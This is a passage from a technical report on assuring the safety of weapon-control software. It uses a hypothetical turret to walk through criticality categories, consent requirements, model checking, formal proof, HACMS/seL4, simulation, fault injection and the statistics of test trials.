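| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Another controller must complete the command, or use the information to decide, with redundant independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | The software informs decisions, but avoiding an accident needs no operator action | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
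| 5. No safety impact | The software has no control over safety and supplies no safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

For a catastrophic hazard the values are therefore 1, 1, 2, 3 and 5. Index 1 requires the programme to analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and to do in-depth safety testing. Index 2 drops the analysis of the code, and index 3 also drops the analysis of the design. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires nothing further.

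If the team does not complete the tasks for index 1, it must record a high risk. The programme manager then decides whether to pay for the tasks or prepare a formal case for accepting that risk. For index 2, the recorded risk is "serious", one level lower.

The category names are easy to confuse with those in Directive 3000.09. "Semi-autonomous" means that an operator selects the targets in the directive, but that something has a chance to catch a software error in the standard. A weapon whose operator selects every target can still contain category 1 software, such as a routine that ends a burst too quickly for anyone to correct it.

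These values come from the 2012 text. The Department of Defense issued a revised version, Change 1, on 27 September 2023. According to Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, the revision defined civilian harm, added measures against it to the examples of requirements that a programme must identify and document, and made minor wording changes. Hales lists no change to the software tables. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), still listed that version as the most current in June 2026. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, report that a review found 62 gaps in the standard, but that a new edition would follow only if a joint working group recommended it and a standardization council approved it.

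### When an operator counts as a safeguard

A team that wants to save money has a reason to argue for a higher category number. For a catastrophic hazard, the saving starts at category 3, where the programme no longer has to analyse the code. Moving from category 1 to category 2 saves nothing because both give index 1, so having time to detect a problem and intervene does not by itself reduce the work required when a life is at stake.

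The turret's software does not fit category 3, even though the gun needs an operator's consent to fire. Category 3 commands need another controller to complete them, but here the software sends the fire command after the operator consents, and no other controller has to act before the gun fires. The category also requires redundant, independent safeguards for each hazardous condition, but the operator sees the scene through the same software that chooses the target. If that software puts the marker on the wrong man, the operator has no separate evidence of the mistake.

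The operator may also be unable to stop the gun in time. Suppose it is already firing at the armed man when the software switches to the farmer. The change takes 0.4 seconds to reach the screen, the operator needs perhaps a second to notice it and let go, and the loss of consent takes another 0.1 seconds to reach the turret. In those 1.5 seconds, at ten rounds a second, the gun fires 15 rounds, nearly all of them at or towards the farmer. If the software had to hold fire for three seconds after each change of target, the same operator would have 1.5 seconds to spare.

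It is fair to count a human operator as the safeguard for a hazard if the operator can see the hazard through a source that the faulty software does not control, has a planned response, and can carry out that response through a path that bypasses the software. There must also be enough time for a slow reaction, and trials must show that operators notice the hazard. The turret's operator meets the first three conditions for a false fire command on a quiet day, because leaving the arming switch off needs no view of the target and no quick reaction. When the marker jumps, the operator meets few of the conditions.

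The wording of the standard is looser than this. Its list of definitions has no entry for "control entity", the term it uses for whoever or whatever intervenes. Category 2 also includes displays that require immediate operator action, assuming the time available "does not exceed the time required" for an adequate response. Read literally, this includes a display that gives the operator too little time. For a critical hazard, putting such a display in Category 2 would still change the index from 1 to 2 and remove the analysis of the code.

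Elsewhere the Department of Defense is more cautious about relying on people. It ranks safeguards from most to least effective: remove the hazard, change the design to reduce the risk, add an engineered device, give a warning, and only then rely on signs, procedures, protective equipment and training. Teams should avoid using that last group alone for catastrophic and critical hazards. By this ranking, the best remedy for the mistaken consent would be to let only the operator change the target. That would slow the response when several attackers approach at once, which is why the turret ranks targets automatically. Matching each consent to a target is an engineered safeguard, so it ranks above a flashing marker, which is a warning, and above telling operators to look twice, which is training.

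### Four requirements for the turret

The team decides to keep automatic ranking and match each consent to a track. It writes four requirements:

1. The software shall command fire only while the newest consent message is no more than 0.3 seconds old and names the track at which the gun is pointing. The message shall name the track that the screen marked when the operator pressed the trigger.
2. The software shall discard consent and wait for a new press whenever the target comes within two metres of another person or vehicle, is out of view for more than 0.2 seconds, or the software restarts. The console shall ignore any press in the first 0.5 seconds after the marker moves on the screen.
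3. When the operator releases the trigger or the link fails, a relay that works independently of the tracking software shall cut the firing current within 0.5 seconds.
4. When the gun is armed, loaded and pointing at a marked target, and nothing in requirements 1 to 3 prevents firing, the first round shall leave the barrel within 0.7 seconds of a press in at least 99 of 100 trials.

A simpler version of requirement 1, in which each message named whatever track the screen was marking, would not have saved the farmer. The operator is still holding the trigger when the marker moves, so the next message would name track 18 and the gun would fire. Requirement 1 prevents this by fixing the track when the operator presses the trigger. An operator could still press the trigger just after the marker has moved, before noticing the change, so requirement 2 blocks the trigger for half a second. The limit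 of 0.3 seconds allows for one lost message, since a message is normally 0.2 seconds old when the next one arrives.

Testers can derive a test from each requirement. They can send consent messages that are old or have the wrong track number, and any shot is a failure. They can move dummies past each other at measured distances. For requirement 3, they can freeze the software while it is commanding fire, release the trigger and measure how long the current takes to stop. Engineers can also try to prove a version of requirement 1 for every sequence of messages. Requirement 4 is needed because a turret without power would meet the other three but leave the gate undefended.

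All of this can fail if the requirements are wrong. Suppose the team chose two metres after trials with people crossing an empty range in clear weather. In dust, the tracker might confuse people who pass three metres apart. The label "track 17" would move from the armed man to the farmer, the operator's consent would still apply to track 17, and the gun would kill the farmer without violating requirement 2. A correct proof that the code meets the requirement would not prevent this. A missing requirement is even harder to notice than a wrong number. For example, nothing in the list covers an armed man who drops his weapon just before the operator presses the trigger, while the delayed picture still shows him holding it.

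The Department of Defense warns that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often incomplete, inconsistent, untestable, or too broad or narrow. Specifying requirements late makes these problems worse. Demir (2005) observes in *Analysis of TLCharts for Weapon Systems Software Development* that engineers commonly specify correctness properties only after design, prototyping or coding. By then the code may already depend on a bad assumption.

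Checking the requirements before anyone writes the code helps with part of this. In *Software Safety Analysis of a Flight Guidance System*, Tribble, Miller and Lempia (2004) used fault trees to trace the hazards of a regional jet's guidance software, such as a wrong indication of the current mode, to specific safety properties. They then used a model checker to show that a model of the requirements had all of those properties. The same approach could show whether the turret's requirements ever allow fire at a track that nobody approved. But it could not detect that two metres is too short, because that depends on how the real tracker behaves in dust, or provide safety properties for hazards that the analysts had missed.

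A simple precaution is to write each assumption beside the requirement that depends on it. Requirement 2 would carry a note that the tracker is assumed to distinguish people standing two metres apart, and that this has been shown only in clear-weather trials. Testers would then know to try dust and crowds, and anyone who later moved the turret to a busy border crossing would know to recheck the two-metre figure.

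## Checking the code by review, analysis and proof

The turret team has its four requirements, and its programmers have written perhaps 20,000 lines of code to meet them. Engineers can check the code against the requirements by reading it, by analysing it with other software, or by proving mathematically that it has a stated property. Proof gives the strongest result, but it takes the most work and usually covers only part of a program, so reading and analysis are still necessary.

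### Review and coding rules

In an independent review, engineers who did not write the code compare it with the requirements and look for mistakes. They can notice problems that no tool would detect, including mistakes in the requirements. A reviewer who knew about the turret's video delay might ask why a consent message contains no track number.

Reviewers are more likely to miss faults that depend on distant parts of a program or on an unusual order of events. For example, each of the Patriot's two time conversions could have looked reasonable on its own. Review is also slow. Four people reading together at 150 lines an hour would need 133 hours, or 533 person-hours, to read the turret's code. A million-line program like the Patriot's would take nearly 27,000 person-hours, or about 16 years' work for one person. A team with a program that size has to choose which parts to read closely.

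Coding rules ban constructions that often go wrong. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues) describes Ivory, a programming language that enforces such rules automatically. In Ivory, arrays have a fixed length, and a program cannot do arithmetic on memory addresses. A programmer who converts a number to a smaller format must specify what happens if the number does not fit. A conversion without that protection destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996.

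Rules can also stop programmers from mixing different kinds of number. If the Patriot's programmers had used a language that let them give the results of the old and new time conversions different types, the compiler could have rejected any attempt to subtract one from the other. Checking such rules takes seconds, but applying them to an old program can mean rewriting it. Cofer's team rewrote all the flight control functions of a small drone in Ivory. A turret program that followed every rule could still fire at the farmer.

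### Static analysis

Static analysis examines a program without running it. Simple tools search for suspicious patterns, such as reading a variable before giving it a value. A stronger method, abstract interpretation, calculates for each variable a range that is certain to include every value the variable can take.

Suppose the turret's software subtracts the gun's present bearing from the bearing it needs. Both are whole numbers from 0 to 359, so the result can range from −359 to 359. If the program stores it in a variable that holds only −128 to 127, the analyser produces a warning. The warning would be false if another routine ensured that the two numbers never differed by more than 60, but an analyser that tracks each variable separately would not detect this. Engineers then have to investigate the warning or use a slower, more precise analysis.

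In *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013), engineers from two aircraft makers and their partners describe using formal verification in practice. Dassault Aviation tried it on flight control software for business jets, in units of about 50,000 lines. Its engineers wanted to prove that a few hundred conditions inside the program always held, even with abnormal inputs. They proved about 85 per cent of them by abstract interpretation and used theorem proving for the rest. Dassault could not compare the cost with that of testing because its engineers had previously justified these conditions by hand.

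Static analysis is good at finding arithmetic faults and can also calculate a program's longest running time. But it does not detect a wrong answer within the permitted range. If a gun's software averages bearings of 359 and 1 degrees and gets 180 instead of 0, static analysis would give no warning, because 180 is a valid bearing.

### Structural coverage

Structural coverage measures how much of a program a set of tests has exercised. Suppose the turret's code contains this line:

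```
if armed and consent_is_recent and barrel_in_safe_arc then fire
```

One test in which all three conditions hold runs the whole line. Adding a second test, in which the gun should not fire, covers both outcomes. Civil aviation sets a stricter standard for its most critical software, requiring testers to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. That takes four tests here: one in which all three conditions are true, and three in which only one is false, a different one each time.

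All four tests can pass even if the line never compares the approved track with the target. Coverage measures only the code that exists, so it cannot detect a condition the programmer left out. A line also counts as covered even if most of the values it can process are never tested. The Patriot's time conversion, for example, would have counted as covered soon after the system was switched on.

Coverage can still reveal missing tests and code that serves no requirement. Collecting it is part of an expensive process. Moy and Ledinot cite an estimate that aviation projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on other development. They add that from 1992 to 2013 nobody attributed a death to software under the aviation standard that failed to implement its requirements. That record does not cover deaths caused by wrong requirements.

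### Model checking the turret

A model checker takes a simplified description of a system, called a model, and a property the system should have. It explores every state the model can reach. If a state violates the property, the checker produces a counterexample, which is a list of the steps that lead to that state.

A small model of the original turret needs three variables:

- The mode is safe, armed, tracking, consent given or firing.
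- The target is the track at which the gun is pointing, either 17 or 18, or none before the software picks one.
- The approved track is the one the operator saw marked when giving the consent that the software now holds. It is "none" when the software holds no consent.

The operator arms the gun, the software picks a target, and the operator presses the trigger. The gun fires once the barrel is in line. If the operator lets go of the trigger or the consent messages stop for more than 0.3 seconds, the mode returns to tracking. The software can change the target at any time after picking one. For now, the team assumes that the screen always marks the current target.

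In words, the property is "never fire without current consent for this target". In temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic, it is:

```
AG (mode = firing -> approved = target)
```

"A" means on every possible path, "G" means at every moment, and the arrow means "if … then". Because "none" never equals a track number, the formula also forbids firing without any consent.

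The model can reach 12 states. Two of them violate the property, and this counterexample leads to one of them:

| Step | Event | Mode | Target | Approved track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | Safe | None | None |
| 1 | The operator arms the gun | Armed | None | None |
| 2 | The software picks the armed man | Tracking | 17 | None |
| 3 | The operator presses the trigger | Consent given | 17 | 17 |
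| 4 | The software switches to the farmer | Consent given | 18 | 17 |
| 5 | The barrel comes into line and the gun fires | Firing | 18 | 17 |

The obvious repair is to make the software discard consent and wait for a new press whenever it changes the target. The team makes this change in the model and runs the checker again. The model now has eight reachable states, and none violates the property.

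However, this result depends on the assumption about the screen, which in reality runs 0.4 seconds late. To remove the assumption, the team lets the screen in the model mark either track at any moment, which covers a delay of any length. The next check produces a new counterexample, in which the software switches from the armed man to the farmer and discards the old consent. The operator, who still sees the marker on the armed man, presses the trigger again, and the gun fires at the farmer.

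The second repair is the team's first requirement, which ties each consent to the track the operator saw marked. With both repairs, the model again has eight reachable states, all of which satisfy the property however late the screen is.

A turret that never fired would satisfy it too. The team therefore adds a second property:

```
AG (mode = tracking -> EF (mode = firing))
```

"EF" means that on some path the gun eventually fires. The repaired model has this property, but the formula does not show that the gun fires within 0.7 seconds. To check that, the team would need a model with a clock.

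### How large a model can be

Anyone can check 12 states by hand, but the number of states grows quickly. *Software Model Checking Takes Off* (Miller, Whalen and Cofer, 2010) describes a microwave oven that must not cook with its door open. Its controller has a few modes and two timers that count up to 639, which give it 9.8 million reachable states. The checker found that the oven would continue cooking after someone opened the door, because the rule for counting down the timer took priority over the rule for stopping. Reversing the priorities fixed the error.

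A program with ten 32-bit numbers has about 10<sup>96</sup> possible states, more than the number of atoms in the universe. Some checkers use logical formulas to represent large sets of states instead of listing each one, and Miller and colleagues analysed models with more than 10<sup>120</sup> reachable states. This works best when each variable is yes-or-no or has only a few possible values. Engineers can often replace a measurement with such a variable. For example, the turret model could include "another person is within two metres" as a yes-or-no input, and the team could check the distance calculation separately.

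### Model checking against testing on a drone

The US Air Force Research Laboratory sponsored a direct comparison of model checking and testing on part of a military drone's flight control software. Two teams worked from the same requirements. Lockheed Martin, which had developed the software, wrote and ran tests, while the avionics company Rockwell Collins used a model checker. The code combined readings from groups of three sensors and excluded any sensor that appeared to have failed. It controlled an aircraft rather than a weapon, but weapons also have to combine readings from sensors that disagree.

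The model-checking team wrote 62 properties and found 12 errors. The testers found none.

*Integration of Formal Analysis into a Model-Based Software Development Process* (Whalen, Cofer and colleagues, 2008) explains one of the errors. The software compared the three sensors at regular intervals and counted how many times in a row one of them disagreed with the other two. When the count reached a limit, the software declared that sensor failed. But all three sensors shared one counter. With a limit of five, if sensor A disagreed four times and then sensor B disagreed once, the software would declare B failed after a single bad reading. Testing would have revealed the error only if two sensors went wrong one after the other at exactly the right moment. The engineers fixed it by giving each sensor its own counter.

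The work took 399.8 hours, and the largest part went into extending the tools to handle Lockheed Martin's models. After that, checking all 62 properties took about seven minutes. When Lockheed Martin supplied a revised design with ten more requirements, the team needed about eight hours to prepare it, run the checks and trace six violations to one error.

The 12 to 0 result exaggerates the difference. The testers did not run a comprehensive test programme, and Lockheed Martin judged that none of the 12 errors could affect flight safety. Three concerned requirements that the programmers had not yet implemented, one was a duplicate, and two led to changes in the requirements. The other six were design errors. Storm (2009), in *Toward Practical Formal Analysis of Flight Control Systems*, estimates that a full test programme would probably have found three of them.

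The accounts also seem to differ on effort. Miller and colleagues report that the testers spent almost half as much time as the model-checking team, whereas Storm appears to attribute 60 per cent of the total effort to testing in his slides. Storm may have left out the one-off work on the tools. Both teams concluded that model checking was the more cost-effective way to find design errors, but Miller and colleagues had helped to build the tools, and the comparison covered only one small part of one aircraft.

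In the second, harder phase of the project, the engineers examined software that calculated commands for six control surfaces using decimal numbers, which their checker could not handle exactly. They converted the decimals to a less precise format and found five design errors. Because the conversion lost precision, finding no further errors proved nothing about the original program.

### Rare sequences of events

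Ruthruff, Armstrong and colleagues (2012), in *Leveraging Formal Methods and Fuzzing to Verify Security and Reliability Properties*, tried model checking on a timing fault at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons. They modelled an alarm system with two sensors that added intrusions to a shared counter. After ten intrusions at each sensor the counter should have shown 20, but in the worst case it showed 2.

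To increase the counter, a sensor reads it, adds one and writes the result. Suppose sensor A reads 0 and pauses. Sensor B records nine intrusions, and the counter reaches 9. A then writes 1, which erases B's nine intrusions from the count. B reads 1 to record its tenth intrusion, then pauses while A records its other nine. Finally, B writes 2, leaving the counter at 2 after 20 intrusions.

The model checker found this sequence within a few minutes on one processor. Ten million random simulations took about an hour, and the lowest count they produced was 9. Random testing therefore revealed that the counter could be wrong, but greatly underestimated the size of the possible error.

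Sandia's other experiment used more than 7,000 artificial circuits, each designed to accept only one sequence of bits. The researchers modelled them on a nuclear weapon safety device that works like a combination lock. The model checker correctly classified every circuit as faulty or sound. The researchers also ran 1,000 random tests on each faulty 32-bit circuit. None exposed a fault, which is unsurprising because 1,000 tests cover less than one four-millionth of the possible inputs. Both experiments used simplified examples rather than weapon code.

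### A torpedo on paper

Demir wrote a formal specification for a homing torpedo. He invented the torpedo because the details of real ones are secret. Writing the rules precisely exposed a problem with one of them, so the study is useful even though he did not run a model checker or prove anything about code.

In one search mode, the torpedo attacks when it receives three signals within three seconds. A simple design starts a three-second timer at the first signal and, if the timer runs out, starts over at the next signal. If signals arrive at 0, 2, 3.5 and 4.5 seconds, the timer expires at 3 seconds after only two signals, and the next period begins at 3.5 seconds and also contains two. The torpedo does not attack, although the last three signals arrived within 2.5 seconds. Demir needed a second timer to fix this, and a rule requiring more signals would need more timers.

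Elsewhere in the thesis, the same rule allows only two seconds. Under that version, the torpedo would be right to ignore these signals. A model checker could show which version a design satisfies, but someone who understands the target and the sonar has to decide which version is correct.

The formal version of a requirement can also be wrong, so engineers can test it before relying on it. In *Applying UML-based Formal Specification, Validation, and Verification to Space Flight Control System*, Alves, Beylin and colleagues (2011) ran about 220 tests on the formal versions of 44 requirements for a Brazilian satellite launcher. They then compared the formal versions with records from the running software. At first, recording the extra data slowed the program enough to affect the simulated flight.

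### Theorem proving and "always/never" requirements

A theorem prover checks a chain of logical steps instead of exploring states, so it can cover an unlimited range of numbers. Engineers often begin with a contract for each function, which states what must be true before the function runs and what will be true afterwards. For the turret, the contract could state that for any message and target, the function returns "fire" only if the message is recent enough and names that target. A proof would cover every possible track number, not just 17 and 18.

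Airbus has used proof instead of some low-level tests for parts of the critical software on the A400M, a military transport aircraft. Moy and Ledinot report that this took less total effort than testing each unit, mainly because engineers could repeat the proofs automatically after a change. Airbus still tested how the parts worked together and checked that the compiler preserved the properties the engineers had proved.

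Nuclear weapons are a more direct case. They must always work when properly authorised and never detonate otherwise. Armstrong, Hulette and colleagues argue in *Formal Verification of High-Consequence Controls* that testing can show that a device works but not that it will never fail. These devices are often simpler than commercial electronics, which makes proof more practical.

Morris Wright, Armstrong and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods*, describe how Sandia checks software in nuclear weapon components. An analyst translates the system's written specification by hand into a diagram of states and transitions. Engineers do the same for the component's more detailed specification, and a model checker shows that the second diagram is consistent with the first. Another tool proves that the C code matches the component's specification. A formally verified compiler then turns the code into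 machine instructions.

Each step supports the next, but gaps remain. The compiler's proof does not cover the program that joins pieces of code together or the standard library that the code uses. An analyst can also misread the original document. Morris Wright and colleagues explain the method but give no error counts or costs, so their account does not show how many faults the method prevents.

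### HACMS and the seL4 kernel

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme to build vehicles that could withstand cyberattacks. Researchers developed their tools on a small quadcopter, and Boeing engineers then applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly without a pilot.

Both aircraft used seL4, a microkernel, the small central part of an operating system that controls access to memory and communication between programs. Its developers proved that the code meets its specification and keeps programs isolated from each other. When they completed the first proof in 2009, the kernel had about 8,700 lines of C code and the proof had about 200,000 lines. The work took about 20 person-years, of which 11 went into this kernel and the rest into tools and methods. At 11 person-years per 8,700 lines, a million-line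 program would need more than 1,200 person-years.

HACMS avoided that cost by concentrating on the critical parts. On each aircraft's mission computer, the engineers put the communication and security software in one partition and the camera software in another, which ran ordinary Linux. If an attacker took over the camera software, seL4 was supposed to keep the attacker from reaching anything else.

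In *DARPA's HACMS Program*, Fisher reports that professional attackers easily took remote control of both aircraft at the start. They had the source code and design documents and attended design meetings. After the re-engineering, they could not disrupt either aircraft, even when the researchers let them run their own programs with full privileges in the Linux partition. DARPA reports that the attackers also failed during a flight with two test pilots aboard. The exercises did reveal some weaknesses during development, which the engineers could fix.

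In August 2021 DARPA brought the quadcopter to DEF CON, a hackers' conference, and invited people to attack it. Gernot (2021), writing for the seL4 project, reported that the kernel had withstood the attacks. Gernot does not say how many people tried or for how long, so the announcement adds little to the programme's own tests.

The results concern related systems rather than weapons. The researchers proved properties of memory, messages and isolation, but not of the choice of a target. Cofer and colleagues also assumed that any command from an authorised user was legitimate, and they excluded radio jamming because no software can prevent it. The helicopter's flight control computer used a commercial operating system without a comparable proof, and the mission computer in front of it protected it. On the turret, the same approach could stop an attacker from forging a consent message, but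 it would not help if the real operator approved the wrong person as a target.

DARPA (2025) states that the HACMS tools are publicly available and that parts of the US government and the defence and commercial industries have adopted them. AI systems could reduce the labour of writing proofs, and a proof checker would reject any invalid step. However, no public account seems to describe the use of such AI systems on weapon control code, and someone would still have to decide what to prove.

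### What would have caught the Dhahran clock?

An engineer could have proved several statements about the Patriot's software without finding its fault, because a proof shows only that a model has a stated property under certain assumptions.

The model has to reproduce the 24-bit register and both ways of converting the time. If it used real numbers instead, it would represent one tenth exactly and the fault would not appear. Miller and colleagues rejected a similar simplification for the drone because it would have hidden arithmetic errors.

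The engineer would also have had to assume a maximum running time. If crews restarted the system every eight hours, the clock error would never exceed 0.0275 seconds. A proof that the error stayed below 0.03 seconds would then be correct, but it would not apply to a battery that ran for 100 hours. Whalen and colleagues point out that Ariane 5 failed in a similar way, because its designers reused software that relied on an assumption about the speed of Ariane 4. They also warn that if two assumptions contradict each other, no state satisfies both, so the checker will accept any property.

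Even with the right model and assumptions, the engineer could have chosen an irrelevant property, such as "the program never divides by zero". The property that mattered concerned the interval between two radar detections. If they occur at clock ticks *m* and *n*, the true interval is (*n* − *m*) ÷ 10 seconds. By GAO's figures, an error of about 0.0687 seconds shifts the range gate by half its width, so the property is:

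```
For any two successive detections, however long the system has run:
| calculated interval - (n - m)/10 | < 0.0687 seconds
```

With the mixed conversions that Skeel described, a suitable checker would have found a counterexample at about 720,000 ticks, or 20 hours.

No standard method shows when a list of properties is complete. Miller and colleagues note that testers have many measures of coverage but that there seems to be no equivalent for properties. In this case, someone had to ask how accurate the interval needed to be and how long crews would leave the system running.

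## Testing the complete weapon

A proof about the turret's code holds for the real weapon only if the camera shows what is there and the barrel points where its sensor indicates. Engineers can check those assumptions only by running the weapon. They test the software alone first, when a mistake wastes a few seconds of computing time, and then replace simulated parts with real ones until ordinary soldiers are firing live rounds.

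This order is a compromise between quantity and realism. The Department of Defense explains in its 2025 guidebook that methods covering huge numbers of situations have to simplify them, while the most realistic tests are slow, expensive and few. It advises testers to use cheap tests to find the situations in which success is uncertain, then run the expensive tests on those.

### From simulation to live fire

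In the earliest tests, a program simulates people, vehicles, weather and camera images, and the turret's software responds as if they were real. Nothing physical has to move, so the simulation can run faster than real time. The Department of Defense envisages running trillions of scenarios. Running so many can expose behaviour that nobody thought to write a requirement about. For example, suppose two attackers approach side by side, and small changes in their distance make the software move the marker from one to the other every 0.4 seconds. The console ignores any press in the first 0.5 seconds after the marker moves, so the operator can never fire. The turret still meets all four requirements, because the fourth applies only when nothing in the first three prevents firing.

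Engineers then load the software onto the turret's own computer and feed it simulated signals, which reveals timing faults. Suppose the software reads the newest consent message at the start of each processing cycle and commands fire at the end. On a developer's workstation, a cycle takes 0.02 seconds, and the delay does no harm. On the turret's slower computer, a cycle takes 0.4 seconds when 30 people are in view. A message that was 0.1 seconds old at the start is then 0.5 seconds old when the gun fires, which exceeds the 0.3-second limit.

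The next step is often to test the new software on a surrogate, a cheaper or better-understood vehicle. For aircraft, the Department of Defense describes moving from small, low-cost drones to the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter, and then to the aircraft the software is meant for. The turret team could mount its camera and computer on a trailer, with a lamp in place of the gun. This would expose the software to real dust and glare for the first time, and could show that the two-metre limit is too short. A surrogate cannot reveal faults that depend on parts it lacks, such as those caused by the weight of the barrel.

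Those faults appear when testers take the complete weapon to a range without live ammunition. The heavy barrel might overshoot after a fast swing, or the gun's motors might interfere with the radio link. Testers leave out the ammunition because the software may still malfunction. Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018) warn in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* that an autonomous system's software will probably still contain major bugs when these tests begin, and even when users start their own trials. The three work at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon.

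Live fire adds recoil, heat and smoke. The turret's software discards the operator's consent if the target is out of view for more than 0.2 seconds. If smoke from the first few rounds hid the target for 0.3 seconds, the gun would stop after every short burst. Trials with an unloaded gun could not reveal this fault.

Trials with ordinary crews show how people use the weapon when its designers are absent. Soldiers who find that the console sometimes doesn't respond to the trigger may learn to press it repeatedly. One of those presses will then land just after the half-second block ends, before the soldier has looked at the new target, which defeats the safeguard. Trials with crews can serve as both evaluation and experimentation, which Richards distinguishes in *Prototype Warfare*. Evaluation tests whether a prototype meets a requirement, and experimentation shows whether experience with it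 should change the requirement.

Testers can also mix real and simulated parts. *The Test and Evaluation of Intelligent Autonomous Systems (IAS)*, by Figueiredo, Cook and Biggs of QinetiQ, a company that runs British test ranges, describes a sequence for testing an uncrewed aircraft that has to fly with crewed jets. At first everything is simulated. Later the real uncrewed aircraft flies alone over the range while pilots in simulators fly virtual jets beside it, and its software receives the jets' positions as if they were there. This tests the aircraft's own sensors, engine and computers in real weather with no possibility of hitting a crewed jet. After that, real jets fly in a separate block of air, and testers reduce the separation as their confidence grows.

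### Checking the simulation

A simulation can be wrong, just like the software it tests. To validate a simulation, engineers use it to predict the results of real trials, then run the trials and compare the results with the predictions. The Department of Defense asks them to compare the spread of the results as well as the average.

The turret's fourth requirement, a first round within 0.7 seconds of a press in at least 99 of 100 trials, shows why. Suppose the simulation predicts an average of 0.50 seconds with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.05 seconds. If the times follow the usual bell curve, only about 1 shot in 30,000 will be late. If real trials then give the same average but a standard deviation of 0.12 seconds, almost 5 shots in 100 will be late and the turret will fail. An engineer who compared only the averages would have approved the simulation.

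When simulated and live results disagree, engineers have to find the mistaken assumption, correct the model and repeat the simulated tests that relied on it. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, says that testers must use live data to validate and update digital models. Agreement in one set of conditions does not justify using the simulation in another, so American policy requires officials to accredit each simulation for a specific use.

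Speeding up a simulation can also introduce errors. Some decision software works properly only in real time, and running it faster may change the order in which it receives information, so the simulated weapon may behave slightly differently from the real one.

### Making the weapon fail on purpose

Ordinary tests mostly exercise a working weapon. In fault injection, testers deliberately break something and watch how the rest of the system responds. They might cut the turret's radio link during a burst, change one bit in a message, freeze the tracking program or disconnect the barrel sensor. This exposes mistakes in the error-handling code, which might otherwise run for the first time during a real failure.

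The Department of Defense recommends a closely related method, failure path testing, in which testers work through the sequences of events that could lead to a failure. The conditions it lists include invalid inputs, slow networks, exhausted memory and tasks that compete for the same data. Testers cannot try every combination of faults. If the turret has 40 possible single faults, there are 780 pairs and 9,880 sets of three, and each can occur at different moments in an engagement. Some pairs are still worth testing, as the experimental F-16's double failure showed.

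Boundary testing concentrates on values near a limit, or where a small change in the input produces a large change in the result. It finds wrong thresholds and arithmetic that breaks at extremes, such as averaging bearings on either side of north. It can also locate an unknown limit. Suppose the tracker distinguishes two people 10 metres apart but confuses them at 1 metre. Testers try 5.5 metres, then the midpoint of whichever half contains the limit, and so on. Seven tests locate the limit to within 7 centimetres, whereas testing every 7 centimetres would take more than 120. This method assumes there is only one limit and each test gives a clear answer. In practice, testers use statistical search tools and repeat the tests near the limit.

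Long-duration runs find faults that accumulate, such as clock drift, memory leaks and counter overflows. Suppose the turret stores track numbers in 16 bits, which allows 65,536 values, and starts 20 new tracks a minute. The numbers begin to repeat after about 55 hours. A parked lorry that has been track 17 since the first day then shares its number with a pedestrian. If the operator approves fire at the lorry, the software may apply that approval while the gun is pointing at the pedestrian. Testers who suspect this fault can check for it by starting the counter at 65,500, just as they could have advanced the Patriot's clock, but they need long runs to find faults they do not suspect.

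In adversarial testing, people or programs try to defeat the weapon with decoys, jamming, false messages or unusual tactics. This exposes combinations of conditions that are unlikely to occur by chance but that an enemy would want to create. For example, if two attackers discovered that the turret switched targets every 0.4 seconds, they would walk side by side on purpose. The method is limited because testers have to guess what an enemy would try. Searching for images that fool a learned classifier is a specialised form of adversarial testing.

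All these tests need good recordings. If a gun hits the wrong vehicle, the sensor may have missed the right one, the software may have misidentified it, or the software may have interpreted the scene correctly but selected the wrong target. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018) argues that testers must be able to examine each stage, because they cannot tell from the result alone which one to repair.

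### What a run of successes can show

Suppose the turret fails in a fraction *p* of engagements. The chance that it passes *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

```
(1 - p)^n = 0.05
n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 - p)
p is about 3/n, because ln(0.05) is about -3
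                and ln(1 - p) is about -p when p is small
```

The table applies the formula to a team that can run 20 trials a day.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed | Time at 20 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 15 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 150 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 4.1 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 410 years |

Even then, a turret that fails on average once in 1,000 engagements has a 5 per cent chance of passing all 2,995 trials. If it fails once during the tests, the team needs about 4,740 trials to support the same claim. If the engineers correct the fault, the software has changed, so strictly speaking the team has to start the trials again.

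The same rule applies to hours of operation. The shipbuilder HD Hyundai and the defence company Anduril ran their software on a support vessel off California for about three and a half hours, according to The Maritime Executive's *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Autonomous Vessel for US Navy*. If nothing failed in that time, the test would show only that the average time between failures was more than about 70 minutes.

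The arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent. If testers run 300 scenarios ten times each, and the result depends almost entirely on the scenario, they have in effect run only 300 trials, so the bound is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. Failures in war are not independent either. Sparrow and colleagues point out that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly all at once. For example, a dust storm can cause the same fault in fifty turrets if they are all vulnerable to dust.

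The trials must also reflect the conditions in which people will use the weapon. Thousands of Patriot trials soon after start-up would not have revealed the clock fault. In war, the enemy will try to create conditions in which the weapon performs badly. Sparrow and colleagues doubt that testers could draw a representative sample of situations even without an enemy, since nobody is likely to know how often an autonomous system will meet each one.

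Finally, the software has to stay the same for the test results to remain valid. In wartime, armed forces change the software to deal with new threats, as the Army did with the Patriot. *The DoDs Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* describes this as a central dilemma for the Pentagon, which can field new software faster than testers can assess it.

### Butler and Finelli's argument

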